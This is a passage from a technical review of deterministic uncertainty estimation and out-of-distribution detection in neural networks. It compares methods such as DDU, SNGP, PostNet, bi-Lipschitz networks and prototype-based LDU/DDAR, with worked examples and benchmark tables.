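The entries in the density column depend on the feature extractor. The same head failed with LeNet and VGG-16, which have neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation.

DUQ's single score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but it is less clear whether SNGP does. SNGP's variance alone could serve as a measure of unfamiliarity, but Liu and colleagues rank inputs in their main image experiments by the largest softmax probability, which combines the variance with the size of the logits. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that one could try to separate the two kinds by sampling SNGP's logits, but that this would require correlations between the classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

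Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single mixture of normal distributions like DDU's generally can't give both the best density and the best class probabilities, so DDU still needs a softmax layer for the class probabilities. For example, suppose representations are single numbers, with cats clustered around 0 and dogs around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators have mislabelled 4% of each cluster. One normal distribution per cluster describes the density perfectly, but it implies that the probability of the label "dog" at 0 is about e⁻⁵⁰, when it is really 4%.

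If we instead fit one distribution to everything labelled "dog", as DDU does, the mislabelled examples raise its standard deviation to 2.2. The density is then too wide, and the probability of "dog" at 0 is still only 0.007%. A softmax layer can learn to output 4% there, but its output does not measure density.

This problem is usually hard to see on popular benchmarks because their curators have removed most ambiguous images. When aleatoric uncertainty is low everywhere, entropy is a reasonable measure of epistemic uncertainty. In active learning on clean MNIST, DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labelled digits, an ensemble of three with 155 to 185, and softmax entropy with 245. On the mostly ambiguous pool described earlier, softmax entropy failed, and DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 also did clearly worse than DDU.

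### From density to evidence

PostNet, short for posterior network, turns densities into a distribution over possible class probabilities. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) introduced it in *Posterior Network*. For each class c, it outputs a number

α_c = 1 + N_c · q(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples in the class and q(z | c) is the density of that class's representations at z. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which one can read as a tally of evidence. The predicted probability of a class is its share of the total.

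For a cat-and-dog classifier, a clear dog might give α = (1, 401), so the probability of "dog" is 0.998. An animal that looks like both might give (201, 201), and a bird far from all the training data gives (1, 1). The probability of "dog" is 0.5 in both of these cases, but the total is 402 for the ambiguous animal and 2 for the bird. PostNet can therefore separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity within one distribution, using the shares and the total of α.

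NatPN, the natural posterior network, replaces the densities of the separate classes with a single density for all the data. In *Natural Posterior Network* (2021), Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues use this density to set an amount of evidence n, while another output layer makes a prediction χ. The final estimate is a weighted average of this prediction and a default one:

(n_0 · χ_0 + n · χ) / (n_0 + n)

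where χ_0 is the default and n_0 is its weight. With n_0 = 2, a default of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.95 for "dog", the result is 0.948 when n is 400 and 0.504 when n is 0.02. The same rule works for regression and for counts, with other distributions in place of the Dirichlet.

Both methods estimate density with a normalising flow, a network of invertible layers that reshapes a simple normal distribution to fit the data. The flow can represent shapes that DDU's single normal distribution per class can't. Unlike DDU's head, it trains together with the feature extractor. Neither flow-based method needs examples of OOD inputs.

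Density depends on the units of the representation, however, so the evidence isn't a literal count. Multiplying a six-dimensional representation by 10 spreads the same data over a million times the volume, so every density falls by a factor of a million. The ranking of inputs stays the same, but the evidence could fall from 400 to almost nothing. NatPN therefore includes a factor that can be adjusted to suit the number of dimensions.

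### The head or the representation?

SNGP changes both the extractor and the head, so Liu and colleagues also tested each change alone. They trained a Wide ResNet in four versions, with ten random starts each:

| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.027 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
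| Gaussian process only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| Both (SNGP) | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.902 |

| Trained on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% | 0.111 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process only | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Both (SNGP) | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

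Almost all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation made no visible difference to the plain network, and adding it to the Gaussian process helped only on CIFAR-100, where the gain of 0.011 against SVHN is about half the reported variation between runs. On ImageNet, the calibration error was 0.032 for the plain network, 0.079 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.017 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.013 with both.

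The first version of this comparison, which Liu and colleagues published in 2020, gave different results. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process alone had a calibration error of 0.029, worse than the plain network's 0.023, and only the full SNGP improved on it, at 0.018. On CIFAR-100, neither the Gaussian process nor spectral normalisation alone improved the detection of SVHN images, but together they raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a relative of the AUROC, from 0.882 to 0.923. The two versions measure detection differently, so only their calibration errors can be compared, and the Gaussian process alone was much better calibrated in the later experiments. The later version tunes the kernel amplitude on held-out data, which may explain this. If so, tuning the head better would have reduced the apparent need for spectral normalisation in 2020.

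Spectral normalisation appears much more important on toy data. On two moons, a network with a Gaussian process but no spectral normalisation was uncertain mainly near the decision boundary, while SNGP closely resembled an exact Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation also helped on DNA sequences, where a network had to recognise ten known classes of bacteria and flag sixty others. The AUROC was 0.640 for the plain network, 0.658 with spectral normalisation, 0.654 with the Gaussian process and 0.672 with both, so the two parts contributed about equally.

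Differences in architecture and training objective may explain why the SNGP results seem to contradict the large gains that van Amersfoort and colleagues found when they constrained the extractor in deep kernel learning. They changed the architecture at the same time, while all four versions in the SNGP comparison were Wide ResNets, so residual connections may account for much of the gain that the DUE paper attributes to the combined constraint. SNGP also trains with ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty on β. It therefore lacks the determinant term that rewards deep kernel learning for moving features together, and it may need a constraint less.

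DDU's main comparison tests the head in another way. Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with 25 runs per method, and tested them on three sets of unfamiliar images:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
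| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU beat the other single networks on all three sets and roughly matched the ensemble. When trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.875 against SVHN and 0.831 against Tiny-ImageNet, while SNGP scored 0.857 and 0.789. Since both methods use spectral normalisation, Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a regularised representation makes a complicated head unnecessary.

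The results show that a simple density is enough to compete with a Gaussian process, but not how much the regularisation contributes, because the comparison leaves out the density of an unregularised Wide ResNet. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may account for part of DDU's performance, even without spectral normalisation. In their ImageNet test, which used unfamiliar photographs that are especially hard to detect, DDU's density had an AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50, 0.632 with a wider ResNet-50 and 0.517 with a VGG-16. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of about 0.505 with all three. The density head thus needs a suitable network, but the architecture and the constraint again change together in this comparison.

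Differences between implementations are about as large as those between heads. For SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Mukhoti and colleagues and van Amersfoort and colleagues both report an AUROC of 0.940, while Liu and colleagues report 0.960 with a similar network. Liu and colleagues also report 0.984 with the Dempster–Shafer metric, a score based on the total size of the logits, which softmax discards. That is higher than DDU's 0.979, so which method ranks higher may depend on who trains them and which score they compute. DUE's 0.958 comes from another set-up, where its advantage over SNGP could reflect the inducing points or the extra normalisation of its batch normalisation layers.

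The representation still matters. Liu and colleagues also trained their networks with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image so that the network learns to ignore such changes. For the Gaussian process without spectral normalisation, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.855 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation did not improve the AUROC with or without AugMix, so the better representation there came from the training images rather than from a limit on the weights.

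## How else can a network be kept from discarding information?

Besides gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, researchers have tried building networks that can't merge distinct inputs, training networks to retain information, and comparing representations with learned reference points. Only building networks that can't merge inputs guarantees that unfamiliar inputs stay distinct, but this restricts what the networks can compute.

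### Invertible networks

An invertible residual network consists of blocks x + g(x) in which g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. One can recover a block's input x from its output y by starting with any guess and repeating the step

x ← y − g(x)

The true input satisfies x = y − g(x), so each step multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant of g. If that constant is 0.5 and the first guess is off by 8, the error is at most 4 after one step and 0.008 after ten.

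The output of such a network contains all the information in its input, but the differences between inputs may still become too small to use. The function

f(x) = 0.001x

is invertible, because dividing by 0.001 recovers x. Yet two inputs that are 10 apart have outputs only 0.01 apart. A kernel with a length scale of 1 gives them a similarity of 0.99995, so the uncertainty head treats them as the same point.

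As in the earlier worked example, a shorter length scale would fix this uniform shrinking. The map from (x1, x2) to (x1, 0.001·x2) is also invertible, but it shrinks only x2, so a shorter length scale would not fix it.

Severe contraction can also destroy information in practice. If a computer stores the output 0.001x with an error of 0.01, the recovered input is off by 10. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) cites earlier work that found such "exploding inverses" in common invertible networks. The paper therefore argues for controlling both distance bounds, since a lower bound of L1 limits the inverse's Lipschitz constant to 1/L1.

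Invertible residual networks also can't represent every invertible function. When the input is a single number, each block computes x + g(x), which increases with x because g can't fall as fast as x rises. A stack of increasing functions is also increasing, so no number of blocks can compute f(x) = −x.

### Setting both bounds directly

Capping each layer separately gives loose bounds for the whole network. The bi-Lipschitz neural network (BLNN), which *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* introduced in 2024, instead has L1 and L2 as direct settings for the whole network. It computes its output in four steps:

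1. Take a network G(y) whose weights and activation functions make it convex, meaning that its graph never curves downwards.
2. Add a quadratic term to get F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖² / (2(L2 − L1)).
3. For the input x, find the vector y* that maximises y·x − F(y).
4. Output y* + L1·x.

At the maximum, the gradient of F at y* equals x. The quadratic term makes this gradient change by at least 1/(L2 − L1) per unit of movement in y, so y* moves by at most L2 − L1 per unit of movement in x. Because F is convex, y* never moves in the direction opposite to x's movement. The sum y* + L1·x therefore moves by between L1 and L2 per unit of movement in x.

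For example, let x be a single number, L1 = 1, L2 = 4 and G(y) = ky²/2. The output is x multiplied by 1 + 1/(k + 1/3), which is 4 when k = 0, 2 when k = 2/3, and close to 1 when k is very large. Training G can therefore produce slopes throughout the permitted range but not outside it.

The bounds are also tight in practice. When fitted to the function y = 50x, the BLNN reached zero loss once its slope cap reached 50, while a spectrally normalised network needed a cap of about 100.

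The guarantee is weaker in practice because software must stop the search for y* after a finite number of steps. The proof then covers only the upper bound, while experiments support the lower bound. A single BLNN can represent only gradients of convex functions, which rules out f(x) = −x and even a small rotation of the plane.

For uncertainty estimation, the researchers put DUQ's head on a BLNN and removed the gradient penalty. On two moons, with L1 = 2 and L2 = 6, the region of certainty fitted the crescents more closely than DUQ's. They chose these values for their accuracy and high lower bound, without using unfamiliar data. But raising L2 from 6 to 7 cut the accuracy from 99.5% to 51.8%. The looser cap permits every function that the tighter one does, so the failure must come from training. With L1 = 5, no setting exceeded 54% accuracy, and the model was unsure everywhere.

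They also trained on FashionMNIST at half and full resolution, with five runs each:

| Image size | Method | L1 | Accuracy | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | DUQ | – | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.852 |
| 14 × 14 | DUQ with BLNN | 0.2 | 86.0% | 0.876 | 0.960 |
| 28 × 28 | DUQ | – | 88.9% | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| 28 × 28 | DUQ with BLNN | 0 | 89.9% | 0.896 | 0.964 |

The full-size experiment is a poor test of guaranteed sensitivity, because its best setting had L1 = 0. The researchers also kept only 50 of the 784 output coordinates, so distinct images could still get the same representation. The half-size experiment is a better test, because L1 was positive and the representation had more dimensions than the image. Detection of NotMNIST improved a lot in that experiment, but detection of MNIST hardly changed. The networks were small, with fewer than half a million weights,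 and the original DUQ had a higher AUROC against MNIST (0.955) than any of them.

### BiLipNet on photographs

Wang and colleagues set both bounds without a search at prediction time. Each block of their BiLipNet has the form L1·x + g(x), where g has several layers, each connected to the block's input and output. They compute the weights from free parameters so that a single matrix inequality, which limits all these layers jointly, holds whatever values the parameters take. Between the blocks they place orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect the representation without changing distances. For a single number, a reflection can turn x into −x, which invertible residual blocks alone can't do.

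Whether BiLipNet's bounds are tighter than those of spectral normalisation depends on the test. The BiLipNet paper fitted a step function with slopes between 0.1 and 10, and BiLipNet followed the step much more closely than spectrally normalised residual networks. In a similar test in the BLNN paper, with slopes capped at 50, BiLipNet's steepest slope reached 6.8% of the cap, compared with 32.5% for a spectrally normalised network and 99.9% for the BLNN. However, that test left out the orthogonal layers, and each paper's results favour its own method.

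Wang and colleagues compared BiLipNet with SNGP on the two moons dataset under identical bounds. With three blocks and an L2/L1 ratio of only 1.8, BiLipNet separated the unfamiliar points from the crescents, but SNGP did not.

They then trained both on photographs, removing batch normalisation from SNGP because it could break the bounds. For each value of c, the constant that limits g in SNGP's blocks, they gave BiLipNet the same bounds. Averages over five runs show a high price for strict control:

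| c | SNGP, CIFAR-10 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-10 | SNGP, CIFAR-100 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |
| 0.65 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |

BiLipNet is far more accurate than SNGP under the same bounds. But ordinary SNGP, which doesn't meet those bounds, had 95.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on CIFAR-100 in experiments by Liu and colleagues. With c = 0.65, BiLipNet had a lower calibration error than SNGP on CIFAR-10 (0.015 compared with 0.058) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (0.225 compared with 0.117).

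The bounds are also less strict than they look, because they apply separately to three components of the network. With c = 0.35, each component can change the ratio of two distances by a factor of up to 18.6. Together, the three can change it by a factor of up to about 6,400, not counting any layers between them. The comparison on photographs covers accuracy, calibration and likelihood, so it doesn't test whether the bounds improve OOD detection.

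Later work on exact constraints doesn't always include a lower bound. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) use matrix inequalities in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* to cap the Lipschitz constant of residual networks with several layers per block. They aim to make the networks robust to small perturbations, but a cap alone doesn't protect against feature collapse.

### Rewarding a network for retaining information

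MIR leaves the architecture of the feature extractor alone and adds a decoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct the input from the representation. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, train both networks with the loss

L = L_task + λ · (mean squared difference between x and its reconstruction)

where L_task is the usual loss for the prediction. The reconstruction term penalises the extractor for dropping details that the decoder needs, even if they don't help with the label.

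The justification for MIR uses entropy, which here measures how much information a representation carries. A layer with fixed weights can keep or lose information about its input, but it can't create any. For digital images, which have a finite number of possible values, the entropy therefore never rises from one layer to the next. MIR aims to reduce the amount of information lost. Retaining information doesn't control distances, though. Multiplying a representation by 0.001 makes all its distances a thousand times smaller but leaves its entropy unchanged, at least before rounding.

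Good reconstruction does imply some sensitivity if the decoder is smooth. Suppose that the decoder has a Lipschitz constant K and reconstructs two inputs x and x′ with errors ε and ε′. By the triangle inequality, their representations z and z′ satisfy

‖z − z′‖ ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − ε − ε′) / K

If the inputs are 10 apart, both reconstruction errors are 1, and K is 2, the representations are at least 4 apart. This argument fails if K is very large, because a steep decoder can reconstruct inputs whose representations nearly coincide. It also fails if either error is large, and training reduces this error only for training inputs.

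Suppose every training input has the form (x1, 0). The extractor can output x1 alone, and the decoder can append a zero, which reconstructs the training data perfectly. The unfamiliar input (3, 1000) then gets the same representation as (3, 0). The bound allows this because the reconstruction error for (3, 1000) is 1,000, as large as the distance between the two inputs. That error would show that (3, 1000) is unfamiliar, but MIR computes uncertainty from the density of the representations, which is the same for both inputs.

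Estimating the density can also lose information. Postels and colleagues first reduce the representation with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. If an unfamiliar image differs from the training data only in the other directions, this step removes the difference, even if the decoder works well.

Squared pixel differences also bring back the problem of choosing an input distance. A large patch of sky can contribute more to the loss than a bird's beak. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, warn that reconstructing high-resolution images may focus the network on uninformative details at the expense of global information.

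Postels and colleagues found that the reconstruction term improved OOD detection but made calibration ambiguous close to the training data. They warn that researchers who adjust a representation to detect unfamiliar inputs may overfit it to that task. In tests by developers of competing methods, MIR didn't always beat softmax confidence even at detection. Franchi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.757 for MIR and 0.803 for softmax on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

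### Contrastive training and PostNet's entropy term

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) groups reconstruction with contrastive training and entropy regularisation as ways to make representations more informative. Contrastive training typically makes two altered copies of each training image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The loss is lower when the network places the two copies close together and the copies of other images further away.

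This discourages the network from giving different training images the same representation, even when they have the same label. A network that represents only ear shape would do badly, because it couldn't tell apart two dogs with similar ears. But the loss doesn't involve unfamiliar images, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will place birds away from dogs. The information the network keeps also depends on the chosen alterations. If they include colour changes, training encourages the network to ignore colour, which may be the only difference between a familiar species of bird and an unfamiliar one.

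PostNet's training loss includes a term that rewards high entropy in the predicted distribution over class probabilities. PostNet adds evidence for a class in proportion to the density of that class's representations, and the entropy is greatest when no evidence has been added. With two classes, the entropy is 0 for the evidence numbers (1, 1) and about −5 for (1, 401), so the term discourages extreme confidence.

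The entropy term may also discourage the training representations from bunching together, because spreading them out lowers their density and so reduces the evidence. The classification loss has the opposite effect, since it rewards strong evidence for the correct class. Neither term prevents the representation of an unfamiliar bird from landing among those of dogs, where it would get the same evidence. The entropy term therefore protects only indirectly against feature collapse.

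### Learned prototypes in LDU and DDAR

Franchi and colleagues drop the attempt to preserve input distances. They object that spectral normalisation works only with a fixed input size, which is awkward for large images. They and Zhang and colleagues also argue that a small Lipschitz constant causes feature collapse. Their evidence is a theorem about normally distributed inputs with standard deviation σ. If a function f outputs a single number and has Lipschitz constant K, then

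P(|f(x) − mean of f| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−t² / (2K²σ²))

A smaller K therefore keeps the outputs closer to their mean. The theorem is still compatible with the bi-Lipschitz condition, whose lower bound rules out collapse. For example, the identity map has K = 1 and preserves every distance. In 3,072 dimensions, it leaves two random inputs about 78σ apart, although each individual coordinate stays near its mean.

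In place of a Lipschitz constraint, latent discriminant deterministic uncertainty (LDU) uses a distinction-maximisation layer. This layer stores m learned vectors, called prototypes, and compares the representation z with each prototype p_i by the cosine of the angle between them:

s_i = z·p_i / (‖z‖ ‖p_i‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The layer outputs exp(−s_i) for each prototype, so every output lies between 0.37 and 2.72. One head uses these outputs to make the prediction, and a second learns to predict the size of the error.

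Three extra loss terms with a joint weight λ shape this layer. One rewards distance between prototypes, another rewards similarity to several prototypes rather than just one, and the third trains the error predictor. Franchi and colleagues use the predicted error to measure epistemic uncertainty.

DDAR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces LDU's two heads with DUQ's centroids and kernels. It keeps LDU's terms for separating prototypes and spreading similarity across them, but drops DUQ's gradient penalty. The separation term appears to contain an error, because as printed it is minus the sum of the cosines between prototypes, which is lowest when all prototypes point in the same direction.

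### Detection results and ablations

Franchi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the unfamiliar set. LDU with 128 prototypes had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.851 for an ensemble and 0.845 for SNGP. Its accuracy was 88.0%, the same as the plain network's. The AUROC did not rise steadily with the number of prototypes (it was 0.848 with 16, 0.813 with 32 and 0.863 with 64), although Franchi and colleagues conclude that more prototypes help. The baselines were weak. DDU's AUROC was 0.820 here but 0.979 in the larger networks of Mukhoti and colleagues.

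LDU also works for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Franchi and colleagues tested it on MUAD, a set of synthetic driving scenes. They measured segmentation accuracy by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and OOD detection on scenes that contained unfamiliar objects:

| Method | Overlap on normal scenes | AUROC, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 68.9% | 0.862 |
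| Lipschitz-constrained network | 54.0% | 0.842 |
| Ensemble | 69.8% | 0.871 |
| LDU | 69.3% | 0.882 |

In these experiments, the Lipschitz constraint made both segmentation and detection worse. For depth estimation from a single photograph, LDU with one choice of settings estimated uncertainty as well as an ensemble, but so did a single network that predicted its own variance.

DDAR's results on CIFAR are close to those of the best alternatives. With 256 prototypes and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, Zhang and colleagues report the following averages over five runs:

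| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.3% | 0.928 | 80.4% | 0.763 |
| DUQ | 95.8% | 0.939 | 79.7% | 0.777 |
| LDU | 95.5% | 0.945 | 81.3% | 0.822 |
| DDAR | 96.0% | 0.949 | 82.5% | 0.829 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.4% | 0.947 | 82.5% | 0.832 |

DDAR leads LDU by only about one standard deviation in AUROC, but by several in accuracy. DDAR and SNGP tied on CLINC, a set of chatbot requests, with an AUROC of 0.969.

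Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, suggest that the extra losses help. LDU's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.820 with only the loss that trains the error predictor, 0.836 after adding the similarity term, 0.861 after adding the separation term instead, and 0.872 with all three. DDAR's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.813 with the separation term alone, 0.822 with the similarity term alone, and 0.829 with both.

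None of these versions removes the distinction-maximisation layer, so they don't show how much the layer contributes. The closest comparison is between DDAR and DUQ, which share a head. DDAR did better, especially on CIFAR-100, but it also adds extra losses and drops the gradient penalty.

### Did the prototypes prevent collapse?

The experiments show better detection, but not that prototypes prevent feature collapse. A higher AUROC could also come from a better score on an equally collapsed representation. LDU's error predictor, for instance, provides a new score as well as a new training signal. Testing for collapse would require measuring the distance between the representations of familiar and unfamiliar images, or searching for different images with nearly the same representation.

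Franchi and colleagues illustrate feature collapse with the two-moons dataset, whose two classes form crescents. In a two-dimensional projection, the representations of the classes overlapped in a plain network, while LDU's layer separated them. But the projection includes only the two training classes, so it doesn't show where unfamiliar data would land. After ordinary training, LDU was uncertain only between the crescents. It became uncertain around the data only when they retrained the error predictor on artificial outliers. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the features keep familiar and unfamiliar data apart.

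Zhang and colleagues give somewhat better evidence for DDAR, because their projection includes unfamiliar points. A plain network squashed these points and both classes onto a line, while DDAR kept the three groups apart. DDAR was also uncertain away from the crescents, without training on outliers. But the experiment used one toy data set and a feature extractor with twelve residual layers, which may have helped to preserve distances. It doesn't test the claim that DDAR works with any architecture.

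DDAR isn't mathematically guaranteed to preserve information either. Zhang and colleagues call it "distance preserving" because a change in z can change the layer's output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, but this is only an upper bound. Even that bound holds only if z stays away from zero. If z moves from 0.001 to −0.001 along a prototype's direction, its cosine similarity with the prototype changes from 1 to −1 and the output changes by 2.35, over a thousand times the distance moved.

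The layer also discards information by design. The cosine depends only on direction, so z and 10z give exactly the same output. If images of dogs have representations near z and an unfamiliar image has the representation 10z, a head that measured distance from z could flag the unfamiliar image, but the heads in LDU and DDAR can't.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Guarantee for unfamiliar inputs | Architecture | Added cost | Choice of input distance |
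|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible residual network | Distinct outputs, possibly very close | Residual blocks of constant dimension | Estimating layer norms in training | Euclidean |
| BLNN | Chosen L1 and L2 | Gradients of convex functions | About ten times the computation | Euclidean |
| BiLipNet | Chosen L1 and L2 | Special residual and orthogonal layers | About 1.5 times the weights of a spectrally normalised network | Euclidean |
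| MIR | None | Any, plus a decoder | Training the decoder | Squared pixel difference |
| Contrastive training | None | Any | Processing altered copies | Implied by the alterations |
| LDU and DDAR | None | Any with a vector representation | 7% to 12% longer training for LDU | None |

The BLNN uses a formula that computes the training gradient from y* alone, without tracking every step of the search. This reduces computation by a further factor of about 10 and memory by a further factor of about 100. LDU took 14 milliseconds per image for segmentation, the same as the plain network, while the ensemble took 56. MIR's decoder isn't needed at prediction time, because the uncertainty comes from the density.

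LDU and DDAR are easier to apply to images because they don't use a distance between inputs, but without one, nothing in their training makes the network preserve a feature that doesn't help with the task, such as the abnormal medical measurement in the earlier example. A positive L1 would preserve that measurement, but it would also preserve every irrelevant one.

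## Can a suitable layer be found in a network that is already trained?

An ordinarily trained classifier can contain a suitable layer shortly before its last layer, but the evidence comes from a few networks and one easy detection test. Networks discard information gradually, so an earlier layer in a cat-and-dog classifier may already separate cats from dogs while still distinguishing birds from dogs. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss look for such a layer by measuring neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training.

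### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies the training data correctly, and it has four parts:

1. The representations of each class contract around their mean.
2. The class means spread out symmetrically, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to each other.
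3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle. With C classes, the angle between any two means, measured from their centre, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) cites proofs that, if the representations have limited length, cross-entropy reaches its lower bound only in this arrangement. Training therefore keeps moving the representations towards this arrangement even after accuracy stops improving.

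Neural collapse pulls the inputs of each training class together. It can occur without feature collapse, in which inputs that should remain distinguishable, such as a dog and a bird, get nearly the same representation. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one for dog features and one for cat features, and training has moved every dog to about (1, 0) and every cat to about (0, 1). A bird with neither kind of feature lands at (0, 0). If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.01, the bird is 100 standard deviations from both cluster centres, so contracting the classes has made it easier to detect.

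However, a wolf has dog features and is mapped to (1, 0). Neural collapse leads to feature collapse when an unfamiliar input differs from a training class only in ways that the network ignores within that class. Feature collapse can also happen without neural collapse. A network that represents coat colour spreads dogs out, but it may still place a black bird among the black dogs.

### Measuring each layer

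Jimenez and Katzfuss measure contraction by the share of a layer's variance that lies within classes:

r = Tr(S_W) / Tr(S_T)

Here S_W is the covariance of the layer's outputs around their own class means, S_T is their covariance around the overall mean, and Tr adds up the variances of all coordinates. If each class has contracted to its own point, r is 0. They count a layer as collapsed when r is below 0.2.

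The second measure is nearest-centroid accuracy, the share of validation images whose output at that layer is closest to the correct class's mean output.

For example, suppose a layer outputs a single number, with cats centred on 0 and dogs on 10. The table shows both measures for two standard deviations, and for a layer that also outputs a second number unrelated to the class:

| Layer output | r | Nearest-centroid accuracy |
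|---|---|---|
| One number, standard deviation 1 | 0.04 | nearly 100% |
| One number, standard deviation 5 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Two numbers, standard deviations 1 and 10 | 0.80 | nearly 100% |

If a layer outputs only one number, more variation within classes means lower accuracy, but a layer that outputs two can keep a lot of variation without confusing the classes. The method searches for a layer that does this.

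Early layers have a high r but low accuracy, because their outputs still resemble the input pixels, and pixel distance is a poor guide to class. Later layers place inputs of the same class closer together, which raises accuracy and lowers r. Once the network has lost information, later layers can't restore it, so the only way to recover it is to use an earlier layer.

Jimenez and Katzfuss treat r as a proxy for sensitivity and nearest-centroid accuracy as a proxy for smoothness. The second proxy is questionable because the identity map is perfectly smooth but would have low nearest-centroid accuracy on photographs. Nearest-centroid accuracy measures how well a layer has organised the classes. The first proxy is more reasonable, but r depends only on familiar images, so a layer can have a high r because it represents coat colour, even if it discards information about beaks. The two measures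 can therefore identify a promising layer but can't show that it satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition.

### Attaching a head to the chosen layer

The method has four steps:

1. Calculate r and nearest-centroid accuracy at every layer.
2. Among the layers with r above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If r is very close to 0.2, combine the layers just before and after collapse.
3. Reduce the chosen output to a shorter vector.
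4. Fit a probabilistic head to that vector.

Jimenez and Katzfuss use DDU's class densities to detect unfamiliar inputs and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to predict the class. They call this a probabilistic skip connection because the head skips the network's remaining layers. The network's weights stay the same, but fitting the head requires training data, which the user of a downloaded model may not have. They had earlier combined models built on all the intermediate layers, but only for regression.

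The third step is necessary because intermediate layers can have very large outputs. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the chosen layer outputs 131,072 numbers per image, so a full covariance matrix would have 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss estimate the covariance within each channel and ignore correlations between channels. They then reduce the channels and the image positions separately with a Tucker decomposition, which extends principal component analysis to arrays with more than two dimensions.

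They recommend the smallest vector for which r and accuracy don't change dramatically. For the ResNet-50, the reduction raised r from 0.28 to 0.50 and lowered accuracy from 95% to 94%. There are no standard sizes yet, so each architecture needs its own search. The reduction can also discard whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar image from familiar ones, as in the density method of Postels and colleagues.

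### Comparison with spectral normalisation

Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation. When they used spectral normalisation, r stayed above 0.2 until the final layer, so the usual representation had not collapsed. Without it, collapse happened earlier, but some layers before the collapse had nearest-centroid accuracy close to that of the final prediction. Spectral normalisation lowered nearest-centroid accuracy in all but the last two layers, which suggests the network needed more of its layers to separate the classes.

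They found a similar pattern in a small network trained on the two-feature example of van Amersfoort and colleagues, in which the second feature is irrelevant to the label. With a low cap on the spectral norm, the last hidden layer still responded to a change in the irrelevant feature. With a higher cap, the last hidden layer no longer responded, but an earlier layer still did.

To test detection, they repeated the Dirty-MNIST experiment of Mukhoti and colleagues, using density to detect clothing and the entropy of the predictions to detect ambiguous digits:

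| Network | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, intermediate layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
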